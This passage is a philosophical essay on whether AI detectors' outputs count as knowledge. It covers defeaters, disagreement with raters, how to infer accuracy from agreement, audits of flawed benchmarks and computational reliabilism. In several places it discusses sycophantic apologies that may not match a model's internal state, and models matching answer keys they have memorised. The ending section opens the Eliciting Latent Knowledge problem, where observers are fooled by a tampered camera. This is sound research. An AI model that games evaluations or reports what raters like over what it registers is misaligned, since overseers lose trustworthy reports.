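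Most self-reports are weakest on selection. A chatbot learns from human descriptions of thinking and from raters who can't see its activations. Raters may reward a report because it sounds modest or thoughtful, and the state behind it would then have a history like the detector's in case C. An ability to notice anomalies could be a by-product of learning to process text, as in case B. When developers train a model to predict whether it knows an answer and check the predictions against its results, they select for accuracy about the model itself, which is closer to case A.

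Engineers could do the same for the tumour network. Suppose its texture detector is right about 950 of every 1,000 scans. The engineers use biopsy results to train a *monitor*, an added component that flags likely mistakes. On 1,000 new scans, the monitor flags 40 of the 50 errors and 60 of the 950 correct answers. The network is right about 890 of the 900 unflagged scans (98.9%) and 60 of the 100 flagged ones. If the later layers use the flag to adjust the network's confidence, the network has a state that tracks its own reliability, and training selected that state because it tracks reliability.

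If we count the monitor's output as a belief, the network may meet Sosa's condition, which requires only that the believer's view of her own reliability be apt. It wouldn't meet Hila's, because it still couldn't explain why the texture indicates cancer or why the monitor flagged a particular scan. An access internalist could demand that the network also have reason to trust the monitor, but if a second monitor supplied that reason, the network would need reason to trust the second monitor too.

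## When the detector and its evaluators disagree

In case C, a language model answers "yes" because its detector registers a statement as true, and the rater marks the answer wrong. Suppose the answer is true and met every condition for knowledge until the rater marked it. Does the rater's verdict take that knowledge away? If such verdicts never did, a system could ignore every correction and still count as knowing, but if they always did, nobody could know something once an examiner had wrongly rejected it.

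Most epistemologists think new evidence can remove a belief's justification even when the evidence is misleading. Such evidence is called a *defeater*. Whether a rater's verdict is a defeater depends on what it is evidence of, how accurate the rater is, and whether the system can take in the verdict.

### Kinds of defeater

A *rebutting defeater* is evidence that a belief is false. *Unreasonable knowledge* (Lasonen Aarnio 2010) borrows a case from Timothy Williamson in which Fred puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag. He then draws a ball ten thousand times, putting it back each time, and every draw is red. The black ball is still there, but the draws are overwhelming evidence that it isn't. Even if Fred had first thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that he had put in two red balls by mistake, thirty red draws would have made that slightly more likely than not, since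 each red draw doubles the odds and 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

An *undercutting defeater* is evidence that the grounds for a belief don't support it. In another of Lasonen Aarnio's cases, Suzy sees a red object in normal light, and a trustworthy authority tells her, wrongly, that a lamp is making everything look red. This testimony suggests that she can't learn the object's colour by looking, but it gives her no reason to think the object is some other colour.

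A *higher-order defeater* is evidence that the believer has not responded properly to her evidence. A doctor might diagnose a tumour from a scan and then learn that she had unknowingly taken a drug that impairs judgement. Even if the scanner works properly and the scan clearly shows a tumour, she now has reason to doubt her reading of it.

A rater who marks an answer wrong provides a rebutting defeater. A notice that a scanner has been printing the texture from case A on healthy patients' images would be an undercutting defeater. A report that a model has reasoned erratically since its last update would be a higher-order defeater.

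Besides Norman, who has no evidence for or against his power, BonJour's article describes three people who believe they are clairvoyant and persist despite evidence against their beliefs or their powers. Samantha goes on believing that the President is in New York, although news reports and apparently live television pictures place him in Washington. Casper has often checked his clairvoyant beliefs, and they have always seemed to be false. Maud's friends have given her masses of scientific evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. All three are in fact reliable and right about the President, but BonJour holds that none of their beliefs is justified. This is easier to accept than his verdict on Norman, because all three are ignoring evidence.

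An AI system with an unusual detector can be in any of these positions. A model is like Samantha if it keeps an answer that a rater has rejected. It is like Casper if its record with raters is worse than its real accuracy. This would happen in case C, where the rater would reject about 124 of every 1,000 answers from the truth detector although only 30 are false. One network identified sex from retinal photographs in which eye doctors saw no such information. Its position was something like Maud's, except that it had never encountered the doctors' opinion.

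That exception matters because a believer may fail to register evidence that she should have registered. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, discusses Hilary Kornblith's example of a headstrong young physicist who can't bear criticism and presents a conclusion at a talk. A colleague raises a devastating objection, but the physicist doesn't hear it. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief is unjustified. Beddor agrees that something is wrong with the physicist, but doubts that it defeats the belief. In the opposite kind of case, someone registers a defeater that she has no reason to accept. Suzy might come to believe in the red lamp out of paranoia, and some philosophers, including Bergmann, think that even this would defeat her belief about the object's colour.

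During training, a model doesn't receive a rater's verdict as information about the question. A language model can receive an objection later, in conversation, but the tumour network in case A never can. A radiologist's disagreement could defeat the network's answer only if the network ought to have registered it, and it is hard to see how that could be true of a system with no input for opinions.

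### The probability of being right given disagreement

How much a verdict should count depends on how often the evaluator is right. Let *d* be the probability that the detector is right and *e* the probability that the evaluator is. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. If their errors are independent, this can happen in two ways:

- The detector is right and the evaluator is wrong, with probability *d*(1 − *e*).
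- The detector is wrong and the evaluator is right, with probability (1 − *d*)*e*.

The probability that the detector is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

*d*(1 − *e*) / [*d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*].

In case C, this is 0.097/(0.097 + 0.027) ≈ 78%. The table gives the expected numbers for 1,000 questions, with the detector right 97% of the time throughout.

| Evaluator's accuracy | Only the detector is right | Only the evaluator is right | Probability that the detector is right, given disagreement |
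|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97 | 27 | 78% |
| 97% | 29.1 | 29.1 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 29.7 | 25% |

A contrary verdict from the original rater should lower confidence in the detector's answer, but that answer is still more likely to be right than the rater's. If the evaluator is right 99% of the time, the detector is probably wrong when they disagree, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Several weaker evaluators can have a similar effect. If a second rater, also right 90% of the time and with independent errors, rejects the same answer, the probability that the detector is right falls from 78% to 0.0097/(0.0097 + 0.0243) ≈ 29%. Real raters often share misconceptions, so the second verdict would lower the probability by less.

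The 78% also depends on "yes" and "no" being equally common. Suppose only one statement in a hundred is true, and the detector and the rater are as accurate as before on both true and false statements. If the detector classifies a statement as true and the rater rejects it, the probability that the statement is true is 0.01 × 0.097 / (0.01 × 0.097 + 0.99 × 0.027) ≈ 3.5%. Most positive answers in the screening clinic were wrong for the same reason.

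The detector and the rater may also tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both have absorbed the same popular misconception. The covariance of their errors, *c*, is the amount by which the probability that both are wrong exceeds what it would be if their errors were independent. If their individual accuracies stay the same, every additional shared error means one fewer error that each makes alone. The formula becomes

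[*d*(1 − *e*) − *c*] / [*d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e* − 2*c*].

If the detector's and the rater's errors have a covariance of 0.01, the probability that both are wrong rises from 0.003 to 0.013. The probability that only the detector is right is then 0.087, and the probability that only the rater is right is 0.017, so the detector is right in 0.087/0.104 ≈ 84% of disagreements.

Shared mistakes favour the detector over the rater. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so the case doesn't count as a disagreement. The rater makes more mistakes than the detector, so she is wrong in a larger share of the disagreements that remain. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect with the evaluator who is right 99% of the time, where a covariance of 0.005 lowers the share of disagreements in which the detector is right from 25% to about 16%.

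### Disagreement between peers

The case in the middle row of the table, where the detector and the evaluator are equally accurate, resembles what philosophers call *peer disagreement*. Two people are peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In David Christensen's example, two friends who have been right equally often in the past work out in their heads what each diner owes for a meal. One gets $43 and the other gets $45.

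On *conciliatory* views, both should become much less confident. Adam Elga holds that a person's confidence in being right should equal the probability she would have given, before working out the answer, to being right if such a disagreement arose. With two peers and a yes-or-no question, that probability is one half. Elga's rule also covers people who aren't peers, and in case C it gives 78%.

On *steadfast* views, a person may sometimes keep her original confidence. Thomas Kelly argues that the evidence the two friends started with still counts after they disagree. If $43 is correct, the figures on the bill support $43, and the other friend's mistake doesn't cancel that support. A conciliationist can answer that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure that the figures support $45, so advice to follow the correct reasoning doesn't help either of them decide.

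The model and the rater in case C are not peers, since they differ in accuracy and the detector uses cues that the rater can't follow. An evaluator's verdict can still be good evidence about a question even if she hasn't seen what someone else has seen. For example, a biopsy can overturn a radiologist's diagnosis even though the pathologist never looks at the scan. This counts against an argument that a steadfast philosopher could make, that the rater's verdict is no reason to think the model has misjudged its evidence because she hasn't assessed that evidence.

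The calculation treats the detector as an instrument with a known error rate. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explores treating our own reasoning this way, and argues that the approach can't accommodate a person who is rationally uncertain about what rationality requires. This difficulty doesn't arise in case C as described, where the only uncertainty is about who has made a mistake. A greater obstacle for most AI systems is that they don't have the two accuracy figures.

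### Goldman's alternative process

Process reliabilism needs something extra to deal with defeat, because the process that produced a belief is just as reliable after a contrary verdict as before. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman imagines that Jones's parents tell Jones he had amnesia at seven and that his apparent memories of that year are false. They made the story up, but he has excellent reason to trust them. He ignores them and keeps believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman judges that these beliefs are not justified.

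One remedy is to require that Jones also justifiably believe his memories to be reliable. Goldman rejects this because he wants to explain justification without using the notion of justification. He also thinks that animals and young children can have justified beliefs without any beliefs about where those beliefs came from. On his own account, a belief from a reliable process is unjustified if the believer could also have used another reliable process that would have led him not to hold it. (A reasoning process need only be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it mostly gives true results when it starts from true beliefs.) Jones could have considered what his parents' testimony implied, and he would then have stopped believing his memories, so his beliefs based on them are unjustified.

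Jonathan Kvanvig objected that if a competent person disagrees with you, there is always a reliable process that would have removed your belief, namely asking that person and accepting the answer, yet it would be absurd if the person's mere existence defeated your belief. Beddor points out that Goldman had already excluded this case, because his clause covers only thinking about evidence you already have, not gathering more. So a rater who would have rejected an answer if asked doesn't defeat it, though one whose objection is already in the conversation might.

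Beddor gives his own counterexamples. Harry sees a tree and believes that it is there. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a thoroughgoing sceptic in 1975, would have advised, and he follows that advice whenever he thinks of it. Unger would have advised him to suspend judgement about the tree. Harry hasn't thought about Unger, but he could have, and his predictions are reliable, so Goldman's clause implies that his belief is defeated. Someone might object that a process which only produces suspensions of judgement isn't reliable, because it never leads to a true belief. Beddor therefore replaces Unger with an invented expert who is a sceptic only about trees and is right about everything else.

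Case C produces a similar problem without any sceptics. Accepting the rater's verdict is a process that is right 90% of the time, and using it would have made the model give up its true answer. If 90% is reliable enough, the clause implies that the answer was defeated. Yet always accepting the rater's verdicts would lower the model's accuracy from 97% to 90%.

A defender of the clause could say that the model should combine the verdict with its own detector's output, because Goldman asks what would happen if the believer used the alternative process *in addition*. A model that combined them correctly would be 78% confident in its original answer. Whether it would still believe the answer depends on how much confidence outright belief requires, which the clause does not specify.

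Beddor's other main example concerns a believer who can't respond to evidence. Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, then tells him that the search has been cancelled. Clarence hates Victor so much that no amount of reflection could make him believe anything Victor says. His belief about the job seems to be defeated, but the process that would have removed it isn't available to him because of his prejudice. Goldman's clause therefore implies that the belief is undefeated.

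Engineers could build such protection deliberately. Suppose two language models have the same detector, but developers train one to disregard everything users say about its mistakes. On Goldman's clause, an objection could defeat the other model's answer but not the stubborn model's, which is backwards. The tumour network's position is different because, unlike Clarence and the stubborn model, it never receives the contrary evidence.

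### Reasons and broader processes

Beddor suggests that a belief is defeated when the believer has a good enough reason to abandon it. This gives the right results for Harry and Clarence, but a reliabilist then has to explain what having a reason is without using notions like justification. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026), Beddor is cautiously optimistic about combining reliabilism with *evidentialism*, the view that justification depends on the believer's evidence. On this approach, it would matter a great deal whether a system that can't represent its evaluators' reliability has a rater's verdict as evidence or only receives the word "wrong" as an input.

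*Defeaters and the generality problem* (2021) proposes that reliabilists don't need a separate clause for defeat, because defeat is a special case of the problem of choosing the relevant process. In case C, we could describe the process as answering in line with the detector, which is right 97% of the time, or as answering in line with the detector when the rater disagrees, which is right 78% of the time. If justification required a 90% success rate, the answer would be justified on the first description but not the second.

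The second description has a clear advantage, because it makes the effect of a verdict depend on how good the evaluator is. The system doesn't need to represent her reliability, since the success rate is a fact about the system and the evaluator together. But Beddor objects that if someone ignores testimony completely, it has no effect on her belief, and it seems wrong to describe a process as including something that played no part in producing or maintaining the belief. Researchers could check whether a rater's objection affects a language model's processing. It certainly doesn't affect the tumour network's, so on a causal description the network's answer would keep the higher figure.

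### Monitoring and proper function

In *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically*, Ghijsen argues that both men suffer higher-order defeat, and explains this by the proper function of the mechanisms people use to monitor their own thoughts. *A Higher-Order Rejoinder for Reliabilism* (Ghijsen 2016) adds that these mechanisms should have kept Norman from trusting the strange information he was receiving. His belief is therefore defeated, although he has no evidence against it and no opinion about whether clairvoyance is possible. A monitoring failure defeats a belief only if proper monitoring would have prevented that belief. If Norman's clairvoyance built up a good record, his monitoring would presumably come to accept its results, and his later beliefs would be justified.

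Andrew Moon similarly argues in *How to Use Cognitive Faculties You Never Knew You Had* that a no-defeater requirement can explain what is wrong with Norman's belief, whereas a requirement to have evidence about his own faculties can't. This lets an externalist agree with BonJour about Norman without requiring every believer to know how reliable she is.

On Ghijsen's account, the original tumour network's answers are undefeated because it has no monitoring mechanism that could fail. Suppose the network now has a monitor, which flags a scan as a likely mistake, but a software fault stops the flag from reaching the later layers, which would otherwise have withheld the answer. The answer is then defeated even if it is correct, as 60 in every 100 flagged answers are. So a system can become open to defeat by acquiring a mechanism for catching its own errors. This seems right, since people also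 expect more of adults than of infants.

However, a monitor can have the wrong purpose. If developers in case C trained one on the rater's verdicts, it would learn to flag answers she was likely to reject, including many true ones. If it failed to flag a true answer that she rejected, it would have failed to predict her opinion. That failure would defeat the answer only if Ghijsen's account counted monitors designed to predict approval as well as those designed to track truth, and there is no good reason to count both.

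On Bergmann's theory, a belief can't be justified while the believer thinks it is defeated. As Lasonen Aarnio describes his treatment of defeat, a person in Suzy's position whose mind was working properly would come to believe that she had a defeater. Suzy can therefore lose justification either by believing that she has a defeater or by failing to believe it because her mind isn't working properly.

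A system can fail this condition only if it can treat one of its own answers as undermined, though it doesn't need to represent how often its evaluators are right. The tumour network can't treat its answers that way, so it meets the condition trivially. Language models are harder to judge. When a user objects, a chatbot may apologise and agree that it was wrong. If the apology expresses a belief that its answer was mistaken, the answer loses its justification, even if the user was only guessing. But if the apology is just wording that raters liked, and the detector still registers the original statement as true, the model may not be treating its answer as undermined. Researchers would have to look at its internal states to find out.

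*Resistance to Evidence as Epistemic Malfunction* sets a broader standard, on which our cognitive systems have the function of generating knowledge and malfunction when they fail to take up evidence. This might suggest that a hospital's diagnostic network ought to respond to radiologists' objections, because doing so would help it produce knowledge. But a network that was never built to receive objections isn't malfunctioning when it doesn't respond to them. The engineers may deserve criticism for designing it badly.

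### Knowledge that survives misleading evidence

All these accounts try to explain how misleading evidence can destroy a belief's good standing. *Reliabilism and Defeat* notes that other epistemologists instead conclude that defeat is impossible or rarer than people generally assume. Lasonen Aarnio argues that a person can keep her knowledge despite such evidence, even though keeping the belief is unreasonable.

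Her argument uses the safety condition. Suzy formed her belief by looking at a red object in normal light, and could not easily have been wrong. The false story about the lamp doesn't change the light or the object, so if she keeps her belief on the same basis, it is as safe as before.

One could reply that Suzy is now using a different and worse method, trusting her eyes despite a warning. Lasonen Aarnio answers that a bad method can be safe in particular circumstances. A faulty barometer might be accurate only at low air pressure, but someone who works only at high altitude, where the pressure is always low, can use it without any real risk of error.

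She also explains why Suzy *seems* to have lost her knowledge. Reasonable people follow policies that lead to knowledge across a wide range of normal cases. The rule "believe what you see, even when you have evidence that your eyes are deceiving you" can't produce a false belief when followed successfully, since nobody can see that an object is red unless it is. But someone who adopted the rule would also trust her eyes when she only seemed to see something, and in many of those cases the warning would be accurate. So the policy is bad even though it sometimes succeeds. In ordinary life, reasonableness helps explain how people come to know things, so we use it as a rough test for knowledge. Lasonen Aarnio compares Suzy to a mountaineer who climbs Annapurna by carrying no spare gas and turning back dangerously late. We can criticise the climber's methods and still admit that she reached the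 top.

Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, also deny that knowledge must be free of defeaters, but they explain the appeal of that requirement by the norm that one ought to believe only what one knows. Both views suggest that Fred still knows there is a black ball in the bag after ten thousand red draws, which is hard to accept. Lasonen Aarnio leaves some room for doubt about whether he does. If the draws could easily have led him to believe that there was no black ball, he could easily have held a similar but false belief, and that alone might deprive him of knowledge.

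This qualification affects the two kinds of AI system differently. A radiologist's objection has no effect on the tumour network, so an answer that was safe before the objection is still safe afterwards. A language model may change its answer when a user objects, depending on how the objection is worded. Suppose a model keeps its true answer for 70 of 100 wordings and switches to the false answer for the other 30. Even when it keeps the true answer, it could easily have given the false one. It might then lose its knowledge because it changes its answer too readily, whereas BonJour faulted Samantha for keeping her belief despite the evidence against it.

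Lasonen Aarnio's distinction between knowing and being reasonable also shows what a system loses if it can't represent how reliable its evaluators are. A policy of keeping the detector's answer leads to the truth in 78% of disagreements with the original rater, so it isn't unreasonable. With the evaluator who is right 99% of the time, it leads to the truth in only 25%. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions for each evaluator and can't tell the two apart. They will disagree with it about 163 times, and if it always keeps its answer, it will be right in about 107 of those cases, or 65%. If it could tell them apart, it would keep its answer against the rater and defer to the better evaluator, and it would be right in about 97 + 30 = 127 cases, or 78%.

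### Knowing, keeping the belief and acting on it

When a system disagrees with its evaluator, we can ask whether its belief is knowledge, whether it may keep that belief, and whether it may act against the evaluator. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, a system could know something that it should not keep believing. A system might also reasonably keep a well-supported answer that isn't knowledge because it turns out to be false.

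Whether a system may act on a belief is a separate question from whether it has knowledge or may keep the belief. Suppose a nurse sees that a doctor has prescribed ten times the usual dose of a drug. She knows it is a mistake, but the doctor insists it isn't. She may go on believing the dose is wrong, refuse to give it, and call the pharmacist. It doesn't follow that she may secretly change the order. Other people have to be able to rely on the chart, and they can't tell her apart from a nurse who feels just as certain and is wrong.

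Suppose a hospital lets the model in case C overrule the rater. The rule "overrule her when you know she is wrong" would never lead to a mistake if the model followed it perfectly. But the model would also overrule her when it only seemed to know. If it overruled her at every disagreement, it would do so about 124 times in 1,000 questions and be wrong 27 times. The hospital has to judge the policy by all 124 cases, including those in which the model did know. This is Lasonen Aarnio's distinction between a good method and a good method to adopt, applied to action.

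Whether to overrule the rater also depends on the stakes. When the two disagree, the odds that the detector is right are 97 to 27, or about 3.6 to 1. The policy therefore does more harm than good on average if wrongly overruling her does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rightly overruling her prevents. Against the evaluator who is right 99% of the time, the odds are 9.7 to 29.7, so the policy does more good than harm only if a wrong decision to overrule does less than about a third as much harm as a right one prevents.

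These odds matter even when the model's answer is knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person who knows something may treat it as a reason for acting, without allowing for the chance that it is false. Even if they are right, having a good reason to do something isn't the same as having the authority to do it, as the nurse's case shows. The hospital has to decide how much authority to give the model, and it usually doesn't know which of the model's answers are knowledge.

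Many useful actions don't require overruling anyone. A system can report the disagreement, ask for a second opinion, or hold a case until a biopsy comes back. These steps may be justified even when the system doesn't know whether the detector is right. If a patient still has a 25% chance of having a tumour after a very accurate evaluator has rejected the detector's finding, that is reason enough to scan her again.

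## How to measure reliability when the evaluators may be wrong

In case C, the odds that favour the model over its rater depend on two figures, 97% and 90%. A real hospital would know neither figure, only how often the model and the rater agree. The model's detector could still be reliable, and on an externalist theory its correct answers could be knowledge, but nobody at the hospital would be justified in thinking so without a way to infer accuracy from agreement.

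### From agreement to accuracy

Let *d* again be the probability that the detector is right and *e* the probability that the evaluator is. If their errors are independent, the rate at which they agree on yes-or-no questions, with both right or both wrong, is

*a* = *de* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*).

In case C this is 87.6%, the rate at which the rater rewarded the truth detector. Someone who took the rater's verdicts for the truth would conclude that the detector is right 87.6% of the time, which is more than nine points too low. Solving the equation for *d* corrects the mistake:

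*d* = (*a* + *e* − 1) / (2*e* − 1).

With *a* = 0.876 and *e* = 0.9, this gives 0.776/0.8 = 97%. The formula cannot be used when *e* is one half, since agreement with a coin toss is not evidence of reliability.

The correction is only as accurate as its assumptions. In every row of the table, the detector is right 97% of the time, and the hospital assumes that the rater is right 90% of the time and that the errors are independent.

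| The rater's actual accuracy and errors | Agreement | Accuracy that the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent errors | 87.6% | 97.0% |
| 85%, independent errors | 82.9% | 91.1% |
| 95%, independent errors | 92.3% | 102.9% |
| 90%, errors with a covariance of 0.01 | 89.6% | 99.5% |

If their errors are independent, even a perfect detector can't agree with a rater more often than the rater is right, which is why the figure in the third row is impossible. If the hospital did see agreement above 90%, it could conclude that the rater is more accurate than it thought, or that she and the detector make the same mistakes.

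There is no such warning sign in the last row. A covariance of *c* adds *c* to the probability that both are right and *c* to the probability that both are wrong. Agreement therefore rises by 2*c*, here two percentage points, and the formula's estimate rises by 2*c*/(2*e* − 1), here two and a half. The hospital would expect 5 mistakes in 1,000 answers and get 30.

To detect shared mistakes, someone has to find out the truth about some of the questions. The obvious ones to check are those on which the detector and the rater disagree. If their errors have a covariance of 0.01, a perfect check would find, as before, that only the detector is right about 87 questions in 1,000 and only the rater about 17. The difference, 70 in 1,000, equals the seven-point gap between their accuracies. This equality holds whether or not the errors are independent, because questions that both get right or both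 get wrong affect the two accuracies equally.

But checking disagreements shows only whether the model or the rater is more accurate. Accuracies of 97% and 90% could give the same result as accuracies of 90% and 83%. To tell these apart, the hospital also has to check a sample of the questions on which the model and the rater agree, which is harder to justify to a busy pathologist. Only 13 of the 896 agreements are shared mistakes, so a random sample of 200 agreements would contain about three.

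### What audits of benchmarks have found

A benchmark is a standard set of problems with an answer key or automatic tests as the evaluator. Two wrong answers to an open-ended problem rarely match, so if the system's errors are independent of the evaluator's, its score is roughly *de*, where *e* is now the share of problems that the key or tests mark correctly. Recent audits suggest that this share can be well below 90%.

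FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of problems. The changelog lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of the original 350.

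Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". All scores were higher on the corrected set, but the ranking of models stayed similar. We would expect this if the errors in the key had little to do with the models' mistakes, because the key's errors would then multiply every model's score by about the same *e*. A faulty key can therefore rank models fairly well even when it measures each model's accuracy poorly.

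SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects, and automatic tests decide whether a model has solved each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked anything they flagged. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

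Most of the flaws led the tests to reject correct solutions. In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", although the description never mentioned that name and a programmer could fix the fault without using it. In another, the tests covered three faults, but the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones a model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share could be higher. Picking problems this way is also poorly suited to finding tests that accept *wrong* solutions, because a model whose wrong solution passes a lenient test appears to have succeeded.

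OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review counted 249 (34.1%). The engineers formed their own view before seeing the automatic analysis, which helps keep their mistakes independent of the filter's. But neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

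By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers named as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

A model can also match a faulty test because it has seen the answer. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model that has memorised the answer key agrees with it even where the key is unfair, which can produce a covariance like the one in the table.

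### Certifying a source by its own outputs

The extreme case of shared error is *epistemic circularity*, in which someone certifies a source by relying on that same source. If a hospital used the tumour network's answers as the labels for 1,000 new scans and then checked those same answers against the labels, it would find perfect agreement even if the answers were random. A hospital could come close to this by letting radiologists see the network's answer before they write the report that later serves as the label.

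Circularity is a particular problem for process reliabilism. Suppose the network is reliable and a radiologist believes whatever it answers. According to reliabilism, her beliefs can be justified even if she knows nothing about the network's record. She could then go through 1,000 scans, noting each time what the network answered and, based on that answer, whether the patient has a tumour, and conclude that the network has never been wrong. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. The best reply is that reliabilism also applies to her method of checking. That method would give every network a perfect record, so it isn't a reliable way to tell whether a network is accurate.

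Juan Durán's *Beyond transparency* argues that it is circular to justify an algorithm's output by revealing how the algorithm works, because the functions that produced the output can't also justify it. In a separate paper, Durán adds that such transparency leads to a regress and to bootstrapping. This criticism is fair when someone treats a heat map as proof that a diagnosis is correct, but less fair when someone looks inside a network for reasons to distrust it. Finding that a network relies on a hospital's metal markers is good evidence of a shortcut, and that evidence doesn't depend on trusting the network's answers.

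A check avoids circularity if whatever makes the detector wrong doesn't also make the check wrong. Often the simplest check is to compare the detector's output with later outcomes. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) describes SEEDS, a weather model that expands a few conventional forecasts into a large set, typically of 512. If 30 forecasts in 100 show rain, the chance of rain isn't necessarily 30%, because the forecasts come from the model and aren't samples of real weather. The developers had to adjust the figures for bias and compare the resulting probabilities with data they had held back. Even then, past success is a reason to trust the next forecast only if the conditions are similar in relevant ways.

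Mathematicians can sometimes use formal proof. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program can check every step, however strange the reasoning of the system that found it. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For a new benchmark of 68 problems, Epoch AI took 50 formal statements from an existing project and had an AI system write the other 18. Its staff warn that these may contain errors, although they have passed a first review.

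A third kind of check uses separately built instruments. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, sometimes predicts an orderly shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. It also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, using a component trained to predict how far the system's structures differ from those determined by experiment. The developers tested the scores on proteins outside the training data, and low scores picked out the regions with no stable shape. In case A, a biopsy is a similar check because it doesn't depend on the scan.

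### Computational reliabilism

These checks give people evidence about a system they can't follow step by step. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed *computational reliabilism*, a theory of when such evidence is enough. They were writing about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. Their central claim, adapted from Goldman's, is that a person's belief is justified if they hold it because of a reliable simulation. The theory is about the scientist's beliefs, so it leaves open whether the simulation itself knows anything.

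They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- *Verification and validation*: showing that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements.
- *Robustness analysis*: checking whether quite different models give the same result.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations*.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider rather weak on its own.

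Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman, who doesn't require a believer to justify her method. They think his view can't explain why scientists spend so much effort on testing, so they require reasons for thinking that each source of evidence is itself reliable. Verification may depend on mathematics, for example, and validation on a measuring instrument. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends, so evaluators face the regress that externalists hoped to escape. The regress is less damaging here because an engineer can stop when further checks would no longer change what she does, though stopping there doesn't prove that the chain is sound.

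*Beyond transparency* extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and error rates, the second is how well the algorithm fits established science, and the third is criticism, replication and debate in the wider community. To show why the first type isn't enough, Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had learned something real about the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for judging anyone a criminal by their face, since crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network ignored.

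The "criminals" in the data were people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. The 95% therefore measures agreement with those institutions rather than accuracy at identifying criminals. Nobody had measured how often the institutions were wrong, or whether their mistakes were related to how people looked.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism assesses the wrong process, because a person's belief also depends on how she interprets what the computer displays. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can belong to a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. They also argue that how reliable a process must be depends on what is morally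 at stake, and that most users will have to rely on independent certifiers. The first point seems right, so a hospital that uses a diagnostic network should test radiologists working with it, as well as the network alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) moves in this direction by treating the joint performance of people and AI systems as one more sign of reliability.

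The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised the problem that an error can be too rare to affect a success rate and still be so bad that people should stop trusting the system. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) replies that such errors occur when one of the signs of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In Durán's example, the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because software from Ariane 4 tried to store a velocity that was too large for the space available. The software had always worked before, but nobody had properly verified it for the new rocket's flight path. This explains the failure well in hindsight, but before the launch the engineers would have needed to know which check was missing, and they couldn't have learned that from a success rate.

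Alvarado argues that neural networks' errors are opaque too. As *From Hallucination to Reliability* presents the argument, rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, and engineers usually can't trace a network's error to any particular step. The paper answers that they can instead make the whole *workflow* reliable, meaning the model together with the procedures that filter its mistakes or warn users about them. AlphaFold 3 still invents shapes for shapeless proteins, but scientists who heed its confidence scores can avoid being misled by many of them. This works because biologists already knew a good deal about such proteins. The paper accepts that where people lack such knowledge, a reliable workflow may be impossible to build. A detector like the one in case A, whose cue nobody can explain, may be in that position.

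### Eliciting latent knowledge

If a system detects facts that its evaluators can't check, developers might try to train it to report those facts. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, explained in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) why this is difficult. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's internal states may register that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that people watching the camera feed still see a diamond. The developers want a *reporter*, an added component that reads the system's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

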